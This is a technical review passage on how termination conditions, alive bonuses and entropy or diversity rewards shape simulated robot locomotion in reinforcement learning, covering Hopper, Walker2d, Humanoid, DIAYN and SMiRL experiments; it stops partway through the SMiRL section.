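# Locomotion learned from termination conditions without a task reward

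## How ending an episode on a fall acts as a reward

Researchers usually train simulated robots to walk by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring more reward. Each training episode starts with the robot upright and ends when it falls or runs out of time. The designer mainly rewards forward speed, but in several experiments agents have learned to stay on their feet, and in some cases to travel, under a reward that was constant, zero, random or reversed, or that served a purpose unrelated to walking. These results cast doubt on the idea that the speed reward produces the gait. Agents learn to stay upright partly because a fall ends the episode, and they can collect no more reward in it.

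### Basic terms

The agent is the program that controls the robot. At each time step it receives a state (joint angles, velocities, the height of the torso), chooses an action (a torque for each motor) and collects a reward. A policy is the mapping from states to actions that the agent follows, and training consists of changing the policy. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Most algorithms maximize a discounted return, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ times its size. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1; Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, a study of how the design of the environment affects simulated walking, set it to 0.99. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the discounted return that the agent can expect from there on:

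$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

In online learning, the agent repeatedly acts, observes the result and adjusts its policy. In offline learning, it has only a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards, and cannot try out other actions. Behavior cloning uses the same kind of dataset but ignores the rewards and learns to copy the recorded actions. It is a common baseline for offline methods because a method that learns from rewards should do better than one that only copies.

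### Four robots and their limits

Most of the experiments use a few robots from Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's library of training environments, which run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Hopper is a single leg with a torso on top, moving in a vertical plane with three motors. Walker2d has a second leg and six motors. Humanoid is a three-dimensional figure with arms, legs and 17 motors. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner with a long horizontal body. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Humanoid* and *Half Cheetah* pages give these defaults for the current version, v5:

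| Robot | The episode terminates when | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | torso height is 0.7 m or less, torso tilt reaches 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), or another state value reaches ±100 | 1 + forward speed − a small control cost |
| Walker2d | torso height leaves 0.8–2.0 m, or tilt reaches 1 radian (about 57 degrees) | 1 + forward speed − a small control cost |
| Humanoid | torso height leaves 1.0–2.0 m | 5 + 1.25 × forward speed − control and contact costs |
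| HalfCheetah | never | forward speed − control cost |

A state inside the limits is called healthy, and the fixed reward of 1 or 5 is called the alive bonus. The limits differ in how tightly they restrict posture. Hopper has to keep its torso nearly vertical, Walker2d may lean a long way, and Humanoid, which starts with its torso at 1.4 m, may bend at any angle that keeps the torso above 1 m. None of the limits depends on the direction of travel, and only Hopper's very wide ±100 bound applies to speed.

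All four robots also have a time limit of 1,000 steps. A step lasts 0.008 seconds for Hopper and Walker2d, so a full episode for either is eight seconds of simulated movement.

### What a fall costs

A state in which the episode terminates has value zero. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post on how its software reports the end of an episode, gives this as the standard convention in reinforcement learning theory. The zero replaces whatever reward the agent would have collected by continuing, so termination is a penalty only if that reward would have been positive overall.

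Suppose that the reward is the same number $c$ at every step, whatever the robot does, and that $\gamma$ is 0.99. An agent that stays up indefinitely collects

$$c + 0.99c + 0.99^2c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-0.99} = 100c$$

An agent that falls after $T$ steps collects only the first $T$ terms, which sum to $100c\,(1-0.99^T)$. For a fall after 50 steps, or 0.4 seconds on Hopper, the sum is about $39.5c$.

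With $c = 1$, survival is worth 100 and the fall 39.5, so the agent should stay up. With $c = -1$, survival is worth −100 and the fall −39.5, so falling is better, and falling at the first step is better still, at −1. With $c = 0$, both are worth 0, so a plain online learner gets no signal favoring either.

Many algorithms use bootstrapping to estimate this sum without observing all of it, which means they update one estimate from another. The target for a state is the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next state, or only the reward if the episode has terminated. With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a state one step from a fall has the value 1, and the state before it has the value $1 + 0.99 = 1.99$. The value is about 9.6 ten steps from a fall and about 63 a hundred steps away. Although every step gives the same reward, the values increase with distance from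 a fall, which gives the agent an incentive to avoid falling. This incentive is called an implicit reward because the designer never wrote it into the reward function.

The sign of $c$ matters because the usual software sets the reward after termination to zero. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) makes this convention explicit by modelling termination as a move into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and which has its own reward $r_e$. If the agent in the example above receives $r_e$ at every step after the fall, the advantage of surviving over falling at step 50 is $60.5\,(c - r_e)$, so surviving is better only when $c$ is greater than $r_e$. A designer could therefore make survival attractive under any ordinary reward by setting $r_e$ low enough. The paper similarly proves that, with a sufficiently low termination reward, the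 best policy in the early-terminated task is also the best policy that respects the original safety constraint.

### Why adding a constant changes the best policy

In a task that never ends, adding a positive constant $k$ to every reward raises the value of every policy by $k/(1-\gamma)$ and does not change their ranking. When episodes can terminate, it raises the value more for policies whose episodes last longer.

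Take three invented policies for a walking robot. One dives forward at 3 m/s and falls after 50 steps, one walks at 1 m/s indefinitely, and one stands still. If the reward is forward speed plus an alive bonus $k$, and control costs are negligible, their discounted returns are:

| Policy | $k = 0$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dive and fall | 118.5 | 158 | 316 |
| Walk | 100 | 200 | 600 |
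| Stand still | 0 | 100 | 500 |

Without an alive bonus, the dive earns the most reward of the three. With a bonus of 1, walking earns the most, even though the reward for speed is unchanged. The bonus is the same at every step, but an episode that ends early collects less of it, so the bonus and termination together provide much of the incentive to walk rather than dive.

Reda and colleagues ran this comparison with a two-legged walker in PyBullet, another physics simulator. They trained it with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested every policy without the bonus so that the scores were comparable. The default of 1 did far better than the other two. The walker learned to fall forward when the bonus was too small and to balance without taking a step when it was too large.

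With the large bonus ($k = 5$), walking still earns more than standing, 600 to 500, but standing is a local optimum. A robot that already stands could lose 500 by taking a clumsy first step and gain only 100 by taking a good one. Reda and colleagues found the same problem when they let the policy set target joint angles instead of torques, because one fixed set of angles is then enough to hold a standing pose and collect the bonus. A constant can therefore affect both which policy is best and which one the agent is likely to find.

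Termination also keeps the agent from spending training time on the ground, regardless of the reward. Sun and colleagues show, in a simplified case with finitely many states and no randomness, that the guaranteed bound on how much learning is needed shrinks as the share of forbidden states grows, because the agent no longer has to explore them. They regard the health limits of Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid as "loose" constraints, meaning that the best policy would respect them anyway and termination only speeds up the search for it. They assume this about the robots rather than prove it, and switching termination off would test it.

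### Running out of time is not a fall

The 1,000-step limit also ends episodes, but for a reason that has nothing to do with the robot's condition. This is truncation. A Hopper in mid-stride at step 1,000 would have gone on hopping, and the limit exists only so that training can restart from varied situations. The agent normally cannot see the clock either. As the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* tutorial explains, the last state of a truncated episode is not terminal, because the process could have moved on from it, and its value should still enter the calculation. The bootstrapping target covers both cases in one line:

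$$y = r_t + \gamma \, I \, \hat{Q}(s_{t+1})$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ is the estimated value of continuing from the next state, and $I$ is 0 after a termination and 1 otherwise, including after a truncation.

Programs that treat a time limit as a termination produce wrong values. If a HalfCheetah earns a steady 10 per step, every state along its run is worth about 1,000. But if the program treats the time limit as a termination, the last state gets a target of 10, even though the robot has the same posture and speed as it did hundreds of steps earlier. The agent can't fit both values to the same posture and speed. Reda and colleagues found that handling time limits correctly brought significant improvements, especially for HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, which reach the time limit more readily than the other robots.

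Confusing a timeout with a true ending, such as a fall, used to be a common mistake. Older versions of the software returned a single "done" signal for both. When the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for a tutorial on DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, in July 2022, only one handled the difference correctly. Gymnasium now returns two separate signals. The distinction is essential for the experiments on wrong rewards, because an incentive to survive can arise only if the learning algorithm counts a fall, but not a timeout, as the end of future reward.

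Designers partly decide whether an ending counts as termination or truncation. The same Farama post classes a robot stepping over a boundary as truncation when the boundary is only a physical restriction and not part of the task. If Hopper's designers had treated falling the same way, the agent would have kept counting estimated future rewards beyond the fall, and a constant reward would have given it no reason to balance.

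### What a robot scores for standing still

Many of the results come as normalized scores from *D4RL* (2020), a collection of datasets and tasks for offline learning. The scale is

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

so that 0 is the average of uniformly random actions over 100 episodes and 100 is the average of an expert policy for that task. The returns here are plain sums without discounting.

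*Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns for Hopper of −20.27 for the random policy and 3,234.3 for the expert. In published results from robomimic, a software framework for robot learning, one Hopper policy has a return of 2,059 and a score of 63.9, which matches what the formula gives with these reference returns.

Now take a Hopper that stands motionless for the full 1,000 steps. It collects 1,000 in alive bonuses and nothing for speed. Its control cost cannot exceed 0.003 per step, or 3 in all. The score is

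$$100 \times \frac{1000 + 20.27}{3234.3 + 20.27} \approx 31.3$$

and at the highest possible control cost it is still 31.3 after rounding. A negative return for random actions is odd in an environment that pays 1 for every healthy step, and *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a random return of +18.8 for a later version of Hopper, with 3,226 as the optimal return. On those figures the motionless robot scores 30.6, so little hangs on the choice.

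An agent can therefore score about 31 points on Hopper without hopping. The expert earns its other 69 points almost entirely from distance, covering roughly 18 meters in eight seconds if it stays up for the whole episode.

The share of the score that a robot can earn without moving differs from robot to robot. With D4RL's reference returns for Walker2d, 1.63 and 4,592.3, standing still earns about 22 points. HalfCheetah has no alive bonus, so a motionless robot has a return of zero and a score of 2. The share is highest for Humanoid. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* uses a random return of 120 and an optimal return of 5,165 for it, and a Humanoid that merely stays up collects 5,000 in bonuses, less at most 272 in control costs. It would therefore score between 91 and 97 without going anywhere. The optimal return comes from earlier work and is not a maximum, since a Humanoid walking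 at even 1 m/s would exceed it.

### Reward or ending?

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained Hopper agents offline on the D4RL datasets after replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. The resulting policies often performed significantly better than behavior cloning and the policies that produced the data. In some cases they beat agents trained on the true reward. They also kept the robot upright for longer.

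The constant-reward calculation explains only some of this. Random labels between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so for an agent that assigns terminal states a value of zero, they act like a constant reward of $c = 0.5$. Surviving then returns about 50, and falling after 50 steps returns about 20. Li and colleagues write that none of the three wrong rewards encourages the agent to stay alive, which seems too strong for the random labels but holds for the other two. Zero rewards leave a plain learner indifferent between surviving and falling. Reversed rewards penalize each step of good forward hopping, so an online learner should prefer to fall at once. Yet the agents trained on these two rewards also stayed up. Li and colleagues attribute this to the makeup of the datasets and to pessimism, the practice in offline learning of assigning low value to whatever the data do not cover.

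An incentive to stay upright does not explain forward movement, because a motionless Hopper satisfies every health limit. Something else must explain why an agent that scores well above 31 moves forward. The question for each experiment is therefore which parts of a competent gait come from the reward and which come from the rule that ends the episode.

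## Training with the same reward at every step

The most direct way to find out what termination contributes is to remove the speed reward and train online on the alive bonus alone. A search found no published runs that did this on Hopper, Walker2d or Humanoid. The best guides to what such an agent would learn are arithmetic and experiments in which a per-step bonus outweighed the rest of the reward.

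### Why standing still is enough

If the alive bonus is the only reward, any robot that avoids termination until the time limit earns the maximum return, whether it stands still, hops on the spot, walks forward or walks backward. That maximum is 1,000 on Hopper or Walker2d and 5,000 on Humanoid. Discounting doesn't separate these policies, because they all receive the same reward at every step. If the designer keeps the control cost, the policy that uses the least torque earns the most, and that will usually be standing still.

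The learning signal also runs out once the robot can stay up. Before then, delaying a fall from step 50 to step 60 raises a Hopper's return by 10, so the agent can improve gradually. Once the policy and all its close variants last 1,000 steps, they have the same return, so the reward can't turn standing into walking. The agent could still learn a gait if it happened to discover how to stay up by stepping before it discovered how to stand. But the reward would not have selected that gait over standing, and the gait would be as likely to go backward as forward unless the robot's build favored one direction.

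The walker that Reda and colleagues trained with a bonus of 5 fits this picture, even though its reward still included forward speed.

### Random search and the standing robot

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, encountered standing policies on the MuJoCo robots. Their policies are linear, meaning that a single matrix converts the robot's state into motor torques, with no neural network. In each round, the program draws many small random matrices. It runs one episode with each matrix added to the policy and another with it subtracted, compares the two returns, and then moves the policy toward the variants that did better.

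With the default rewards, the search found policies that kept the robots standing still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues consider these likely local optima and attribute them to the alive bonus, which discourages the search from trying policies that fall early. In Humanoid, a variant that tries to walk and falls at step 200 collects 4,000 less in bonuses than one that stands for all thousand steps. At the current weight on speed, it would have to average 16 m/s over those 200 steps to make up the difference.

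Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus from the reward during training and scored the finished policies with the default reward. The search then found linear policies for Humanoid with average returns above 11,500, the highest reported at the time. The bonus can account for at most 5,000 of that, so at least 6,500 came from moving forward. Across 100 random seeds, some Humanoids hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and some moved in a swirling motion, so even a reward for speed left much of the gait unspecified.

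When Reda and colleagues removed the bonus, however, their walker learned to fall forward. The results may differ because the two programs explored differently. Reda and colleagues added random noise to the torques, whereas Mania and colleagues altered the policy and then followed it exactly. Mania and colleagues suggest that the designers probably included the bonus to help policies with random actions, which keep the robot moving anyway and so are less likely to settle into a stand. The two studies also used different simulators and learning algorithms, so this explanation is a guess.

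Researchers often measure progress by how many episodes a method needs to reach a fixed return, but a robot can collect part or all of that return by standing. For Humanoid, Mania and colleagues cite one earlier study that set the threshold at 2,500 and another, by Rajeswaran and colleagues, that set it at 5,280. A Humanoid that stands for half an episode reaches 2,500, and one that stands for the whole episode can exceed 5,000 by falling forward at the end. Mania and colleagues did not consider either threshold meaningful for locomotion and used 6,000 instead. The problem is much smaller for Hopper and Walker2d, where standing earns only 1,000 toward each of the thresholds they kept, 3,120 and 4,390.

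### Where staying alive requires playing well

An agent can learn much more from a constant reward when it can survive only by doing the task. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, remark that a reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in some Atari games. Their example is Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Once the ball is in play, the player stays alive only by hitting it, and scores points whenever the ball strikes a brick. An agent that maximizes the length of the game therefore also gets a high score. In Hopper, by contrast, the agent can survive by standing still.

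Burda and colleagues make the remark in passing, while explaining why they removed the end-of-episode signal from their own experiments. They trained agents on curiosity alone, with a reward equal to the error in predicting what the agent would see next. They worried that the signal would leak information about the true reward, so they treated death as an ordinary move back to the start of the game.

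The curious agents still avoided dying. They had seen the start of the game many times and could predict it well, so going back there brought little reward. With one way of encoding the screen, they outscored random agents in 75% of the Atari games. An agent can therefore learn to avoid death even when dying doesn't end the episode, as long as its reward is lower after a restart. If the reward is constant in that setting, the agent has no reason to avoid death, because the start of the game is worth as much as any other point.

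### When each step has a cost

If the reward is negative and falling ends the episode, the agent can learn to fall. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* with an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. Their policy has only one parameter to learn, a number $\theta$, so they could plot the result for every value of it. The motor applies a torque equal to $\theta$ times the rod's angle from vertical. The penalty at each step is the square of the angle plus a multiple of the square of the torque, and the aim is to minimize the total.

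The best value of $\theta$ is about −0.1, where the motor pushes against the lean about as hard as gravity pulls. Without termination, there is also a local optimum near $\theta = 0$, where the motor does almost nothing and the rod hangs down. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare this second optimum to a humanoid that rests on the ground to save effort.

They then ended each episode when the rod leaned more than 2 radians, or about 115 degrees. This removed the hanging solution, because the rod could no longer reach that position. But a new local optimum appeared at $\theta = 0.5$, where the motor pushes in the direction of the lean and drives the rod past the limit. Ending the episode quickly avoids the penalties for the remaining steps. A weaker push would prolong the episode, and a stronger one would use more torque.

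Balancing the rod is better than falling here, unlike with a constant reward of −1, because a balanced rod incurs almost no penalty per step. But a program that improves $\theta$ by small steps can still get stuck on falling if it starts near a value that makes the rod fall. An alive bonus prevented this, as did converting the penalties into positive rewards. Hämäläinen and colleagues converted them by replacing each squared term $x^2$ with $e^{-x^2}$, which lies between 0 and 1. They write that earlier literature had not sufficiently emphasized the danger of combining termination with negative rewards.

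### Zero reward and the entropy bonus

A reward of zero leaves a plain online learner indifferent between standing and falling, but some algorithms add a reward of their own. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular method for training these robots, gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. It measures unpredictability by the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ of the policy, which is high when the agent spreads its choices over many actions and low when it nearly always chooses the same one. The bootstrapping target becomes

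$$y = r_t + \gamma \, I \left[\hat{Q}(s_{t+1}) + \alpha \, \mathcal{H}(s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $\alpha$, called the temperature, sets the weight of the bonus. Because $I$ is 0 after a termination, a fall ends the entropy bonus along with everything else.

If the task reward $r_t$ is zero and the entropy has the same value $\mathcal{H}$ at every step, the bonus works like a constant reward of $\gamma\alpha\mathcal{H}$ for each step that does not end in a fall. Whether the agent should stay up then depends on the sign of $\mathcal{H}$. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) calls this side effect reward inflation.

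When the agent chooses from a finite list of actions, entropy is never negative, so the bonus can only favor survival. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) built agents that receive no task reward and instead maximize the entropy of their future actions and, in some versions, of the states that follow. A dead agent has only one "action", staying dead, so its future entropy is zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call the resulting avoidance of death an implicit survival instinct.

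The test used a simulated arena of four rooms, each with a food source. The agent could choose among up to nine movements and lost one unit of energy per step. It roamed through all four rooms unless the food gave little energy. When its energy ran low, it went to the food with hardly any randomness, although nothing rewarded it for eating. An agent that moved at random died before it could visit much of the arena.

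This incentive to survive depends on which reward counts as zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also consider measuring entropy relative to a policy that picks uniformly among the available actions. With nine actions, this subtracts $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, from the reward at every step. The largest possible reward is then zero, and an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random gets it whether it lives or dies. The shift removes the incentive to survive, but lives of equal length still rank the same way by entropy.

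Robot torques are continuous, and the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. If a motor's torque is spread evenly over an interval of width $w$, its entropy is $\ln w$, which is negative when $w$ is less than 1. Hopper has three motors, each with a range from −1 to 1. The table gives the total entropy and the resulting bonus, before discounting, at a temperature of 0.2:

| Share of each motor's range in use | Entropy for Hopper | Bonus per step |
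|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.08 | +0.42 |
| Half | 0 | 0 |
| 18% | −3 | −0.6 |
| 10% | −4.8 | −0.97 |

The entropy term gives a positive bonus to an untrained policy that uses the whole action range, but may penalize a skilled policy with precise movements. SAC usually adjusts the temperature during training to bring the entropy toward a target. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) gives the original target for Hopper as −3, at which the entropy term works against the alive bonus. The paper found this target too low for stable final results and reports that scores oscillated drastically during training, but it doesn't attribute the instability to falls.

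With a task reward of zero, the entropy bonus and the future value in the target are both proportional to $\alpha$, so a fixed temperature does not change which policy is best. Whether balancing is best depends on how randomly Hopper can act without falling. If staying up requires keeping each motor within less than half its range on average, the entropy is negative and flailing until it falls is better. If balancing leaves more room than that, staying up can earn a positive return, but it still has to earn more than the positive entropy bonus that flailing collects before the fall.

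Entropy also depends on the units of the actions. In Gymnasium, the inputs to Humanoid's 17 motors range from −0.4 to 0.4, so even completely random torques have an entropy of about −3.8. If the software rescales this range to −1 to 1, the same behavior has an entropy of about +11.8. A zero-reward Humanoid could therefore have an incentive to fall in one implementation and to stay up in another.

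Yu and colleagues first demonstrated the effect on a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, receives a reward of −0.05 per step and can end the episode only by reaching the right end. At a temperature of 0.2, its initial entropy bonus is about 0.14 per step, so each extra step brings a net gain of 0.09. With the temperature fixed, SAC almost never learned to reach the right end. It did learn when modified either to subtract the average entropy bonus or to leave the bonus out of the value estimates. When Yu and colleagues made the right end non-terminal and let SAC adjust the temperature, all three versions did equally well. They expected this because a bonus that continues forever gives the agent no reason to avoid the right end.

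They found a similar problem on a two-legged robot from another set of benchmark tasks, which receives a reward for moving forward and a penalty of 100 for falling. After about a million training steps, most episodes under SAC lasted until the time limit of 1,600 steps. Under a policy saved at two million steps, the robot did the splits on the ground without moving forward. This position let it collect entropy bonuses safely, and the behavior persisted after the bonuses had become very small. The two modified versions, which had the same penalty for falling, quickly got past this behavior. This is the closest published case to a walker learning only survival from a nearly constant bonus, although the agent also had a task reward.

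On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, by contrast, the three versions learned at very similar rates. These robots already receive an alive bonus, so the entropy bonus may add little. Yu and colleagues kept the task reward throughout, so the result doesn't show what SAC would do on these robots with a reward of zero. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), which also trained SAC on Hopper, describes early termination as an additional penalty that grows with the temperature. By the argument above, this is true only while the entropy is positive.

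### When a fall no longer ends the return

In all these cases, a constant reward affects behavior because the agent stops receiving it after a fall. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) removes this cutoff with a continuing version of SAC. The simulator still puts a fallen robot back on its feet, but the agent treats the reset as one more step in a single unending run, so future reward continues past the fall. The algorithm also subtracts a running average of the reward at each step, as is common in tasks without an end.

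Farrahi and Mahmood trained Hopper for a million steps with its original reward. In most runs, the continuing agent earned more reward per step than the ordinary one. But it collected less than 1,000 between resets, which is less than a Hopper gets for standing still. Under this reward, an agent does best by diving forward, falling and being reset upright, because diving moves it forward faster than hopping does.

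The alive bonus remained but had almost no effect, because the environment withheld it only on the step of the fall. If a dive lasts 50 steps, the agent receives the bonus on 49 of them, for an average of 0.98 per step instead of 1. Diving has to be only 0.02 m/s faster than hopping to make up for that. An agent rewarded only with the alive bonus would also lose just 1 per fall, so it would have very little reason to balance.

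Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant and instead subtracted 500 for each fall. Over a 50-step dive, that is 10 per step, far more than the agent can gain in speed reward by diving. The continuing agent then did as well as ordinary SAC when they scored both on the original reward. They made the same change for three other robots, with a penalty of 100 for Walker2d and 50 for Ant and Humanoid, and the two versions again performed similarly.

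Ordinary SAC learns to hop with Hopper's original reward, although they call that reward faulty. The fault appears only when rewards after a fall still count toward the return, because the designers had relied on termination to penalize falling. *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (2019) reports a similar failure in agents that received no signal from terminal states. Hopper rolled and Ant wiggled, and both movements could reach the same speeds as a normal gait. To restore stable movement, the paper replaced the reward functions with ones that included a body-height term for both robots.

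## Skill discovery on a hopper that is reset when it falls

Giving an agent the same reward at every step encourages it to stay up but not to move. Skill discovery methods encourage movement without rewarding speed or any other task, by training one policy to behave in several ways and rewarding it for keeping those ways distinct. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, DIAYN. In episodes that ended when the Hopper fell, it learned to hop forward and backward without receiving the task reward. When another group repeated the experiment on a similar robot whose falls did not end the episode, the robot learned to hold still in odd positions.

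### How DIAYN works

At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill label $z$ from $N$ possible labels, all equally likely. The policy receives the label along with the robot's state and keeps it for the whole episode. A second network, the discriminator, sees the state but not the label, and estimates how probable each label is. The policy's reward depends on the probability $q_\phi(z \mid s)$ that the discriminator gives to the correct label:

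$$r_z(s) = \log q_\phi(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

Here $p(z)$ is $1/N$, the probability of guessing the label by chance. The two networks train together. If the robot happens to lean slightly further forward under one label than under the others, the discriminator learns to use the difference, and the policy gets more reward by exaggerating it. The resulting behavior under each label is called a skill.

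The discriminator classifies one state at a time, so a hop earns the full reward only if the skill can be identified from every state in it. Because the state includes velocities, the discriminator can distinguish a forward hop from a backward hop even when the robot's posture is the same.

DIAYN uses soft actor-critic and keeps its entropy bonus, with a weight of 0.1. For Hopper's three motors, the bonus adds at most about 0.2 to the reward per step.

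### When the reward pays for survival

With 20 skills, the reward per step is:

| Probability given to the correct label | Reward | Reward without the $-\log p(z)$ term |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.3 | −0.7 |
| 5% (chance) | 0 | −3.0 |
| 1% | −1.6 | −4.6 |

The reward is positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance. A skill that it recognizes with certainty receives 3.0 per step, three times Hopper's alive bonus. At a discount factor of 0.99, the return is then about 300 if the hopper survives and about 118 if it falls after 50 steps. Once every skill is fully recognizable, the reward is constant and acts like a large alive bonus.

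Eysenbach and colleagues kept the constant term $-\log p(z)$ because episodes can end early. Without it, the reward could never rise above zero, and an optimal agent would end the episode as soon as possible. They write that the term keeps the reward from being negative as long as the discriminator beats chance. That is true on average but not in every state, since a skill that enters states typical of another skill can still receive a negative reward.

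"Diversity Is All You Need" also justifies the term by imagining a failure, such as broken sensors, after which all skills look alike. The discriminator could then do no better than chance, and the reward would be zero forever, the same value that termination assigns. A fallen Hopper, by contrast, can lie on its front or its back, with its leg folded or straight, and a discriminator could easily tell these positions apart. If the episode continued, lying there could yield up to 3.0 per step, so termination removes a reward that DIAYN would otherwise give.

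### What Hopper learned with termination

Hopper's skills included balancing, hopping forward, hopping backward and diving. Eysenbach and colleagues scored each skill on the task reward, which they had not used in training. Skills that hopped or stood for the whole episode scored at least 1,000. Those that hopped forward aggressively or dived backward scored between 100 and 1,000, and those that fell immediately scored less than 100. For comparison, they cite scores of 1,000 to 3,000 for standard algorithms trained on the task reward.

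A Hopper that stands still also earns a reward of about 1,000, so the evidence that some skills hopped comes from watching them. The aggressive forward hoppers must have fallen before the time limit, because the alive bonus alone would otherwise have given them about 1,000.

The skills that fell immediately are harder to explain if surviving longer increases the total reward. Perhaps other skills already occupied the upright states these could reach, which would make the reward there negative. Or the skills that fell may have found a recognizable way to fall and never learned to balance.

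When Eysenbach and colleagues trained the best skill further on the task reward, Hopper learned faster than it did from scratch. They also reused the value estimates from skill discovery, because DIAYN's reward was close to the task reward for the best skill. This is not very surprising on Hopper, where a fully recognizable skill among 20 earns a DIAYN reward of 3.0 per step and D4RL's expert averages a task reward of about 3.2.

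*Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) describes a similar result with another measure of diversity. It used the Hopper and Walker tasks from Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, with the reward set to zero at every step. A group of policies trained only to differ from one another still learned to hop and walk. Falls end the episode in both tasks by default, so termination probably shaped these policies too.

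### The repetition without termination

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, repeated the DIAYN experiment on the Hopper from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of tasks built on MuJoCo. In this version a fall does not end the episode, which always lasts 1,000 steps.

They trained 20 skills and published images of eight, all from one run. In each of the eight, Hopper moved straight into a final position. They report that almost all the skills held a static pose after the first 50 to 100 steps. The poses were mostly distinct, so they were a good solution under DIAYN's reward, but most people would not call them skills.

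Voelcker and colleagues explain that, without termination, DIAYN gives the agent no incentive to learn dynamic skills, because the discriminator can easily tell static poses apart. A motionless robot stays in nearly the same state for hundreds of steps, while a hopping robot crouches, takes off, flies and lands, and each phase has to look different from anything the other 19 skills do. Either behavior could in principle earn 3.0 per step, but the pose is much easier to find and hold.

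Termination rules out most of these poses on Gym's Hopper, which has to stay nearly upright. The robot can still balance in place, as it did in one of the original skills. But it would be hard to find 20 upright postures that the robot can hold and the discriminator can distinguish, whereas varying speed and direction allows many more distinguishable skills. If this explanation is right, the diversity reward makes the robot move while termination keeps it upright.

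### Was termination responsible?

The two experiments differed in more than termination. The DeepMind Control Hopper has an extra torso link with a motorized joint, so it can fold into more positions, and its observations are different. Voelcker and colleagues also wrote their own version of DIAYN, based on another project's code. Eysenbach and colleagues had found that the random seed made no noticeable difference to the skills, so an unlucky run probably doesn't explain the results, but a difference in the code is harder to rule out.

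This Hopper may also be harder to move. Soft actor-critic performs poorly on it even when the reward is for hopping, so the lack of hopping under DIAYN may be weak evidence about the effect of termination.

Results on HalfCheetah suggest that skill discovery does not always need termination to produce locomotion. HalfCheetah's episodes never terminate, yet Eysenbach and colleagues' agent learned to run forward and backward at various speeds and to do flips. HalfCheetah needs little balance to move, so running may be almost as easy to discover as a static pose. Hopper has to learn to balance before it can hop, and without termination, training does little to encourage this. Termination may therefore matter most for robots that fall easily, though two robots are too few to establish this.

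A clean test of termination's effect would run DIAYN on Gym's three-jointed Hopper with termination on and off, keeping the code and number of skills the same. It would repeat each condition with several seeds and count how many skills were still moving after, say, step 100. Voelcker and colleagues used a Gym Hopper without forced termination for agents trained on the task reward, but they report no DIAYN run on it.

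Two more conditions would help to explain any difference:

- The program could put a fallen robot back on its feet but let future reward continue past the fall, as Farrahi and Mahmood did. The agent would still practice mostly upright.
- The program could keep termination but drop the $-\log p(z)$ term, so that falling early became the better choice.

If the robot still hopped in the first condition, the resets would matter more than the lost reward. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that DIAYN needs early termination to behave as intended. Their experiment shows that DIAYN's skills depend heavily on the environment, but it can't establish that termination is the reason.

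### Minimizing surprise

DIAYN can reward a robot for lying on the ground, but some other objectives discourage falling even without termination. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded agents for staying in familiar states. During each episode, the program fits a probability distribution to the states visited so far, and the reward is the log probability of the new state. For robots, the distribution is a separate bell curve for each state variable $s_i$, which gives, apart from a constant:

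$$r(s) = -\sum_i \left(\log \sigma_i + \frac{(s_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the variable so far in the episode. The reward is highest when the robot's state has varied little and stays close to its average.

Berseth and colleagues tested this on a humanoid that moves in a vertical plane, in three settings:

- **Cliff:** the robot starts in a random pose, sliding toward the edge at 1 m/s.
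- **Treadmill:** a small platform carries it backward at 1 m/s.
- **Pedestal:** it stands on a thin pedestal while the program pushes it and throws boxes at it.

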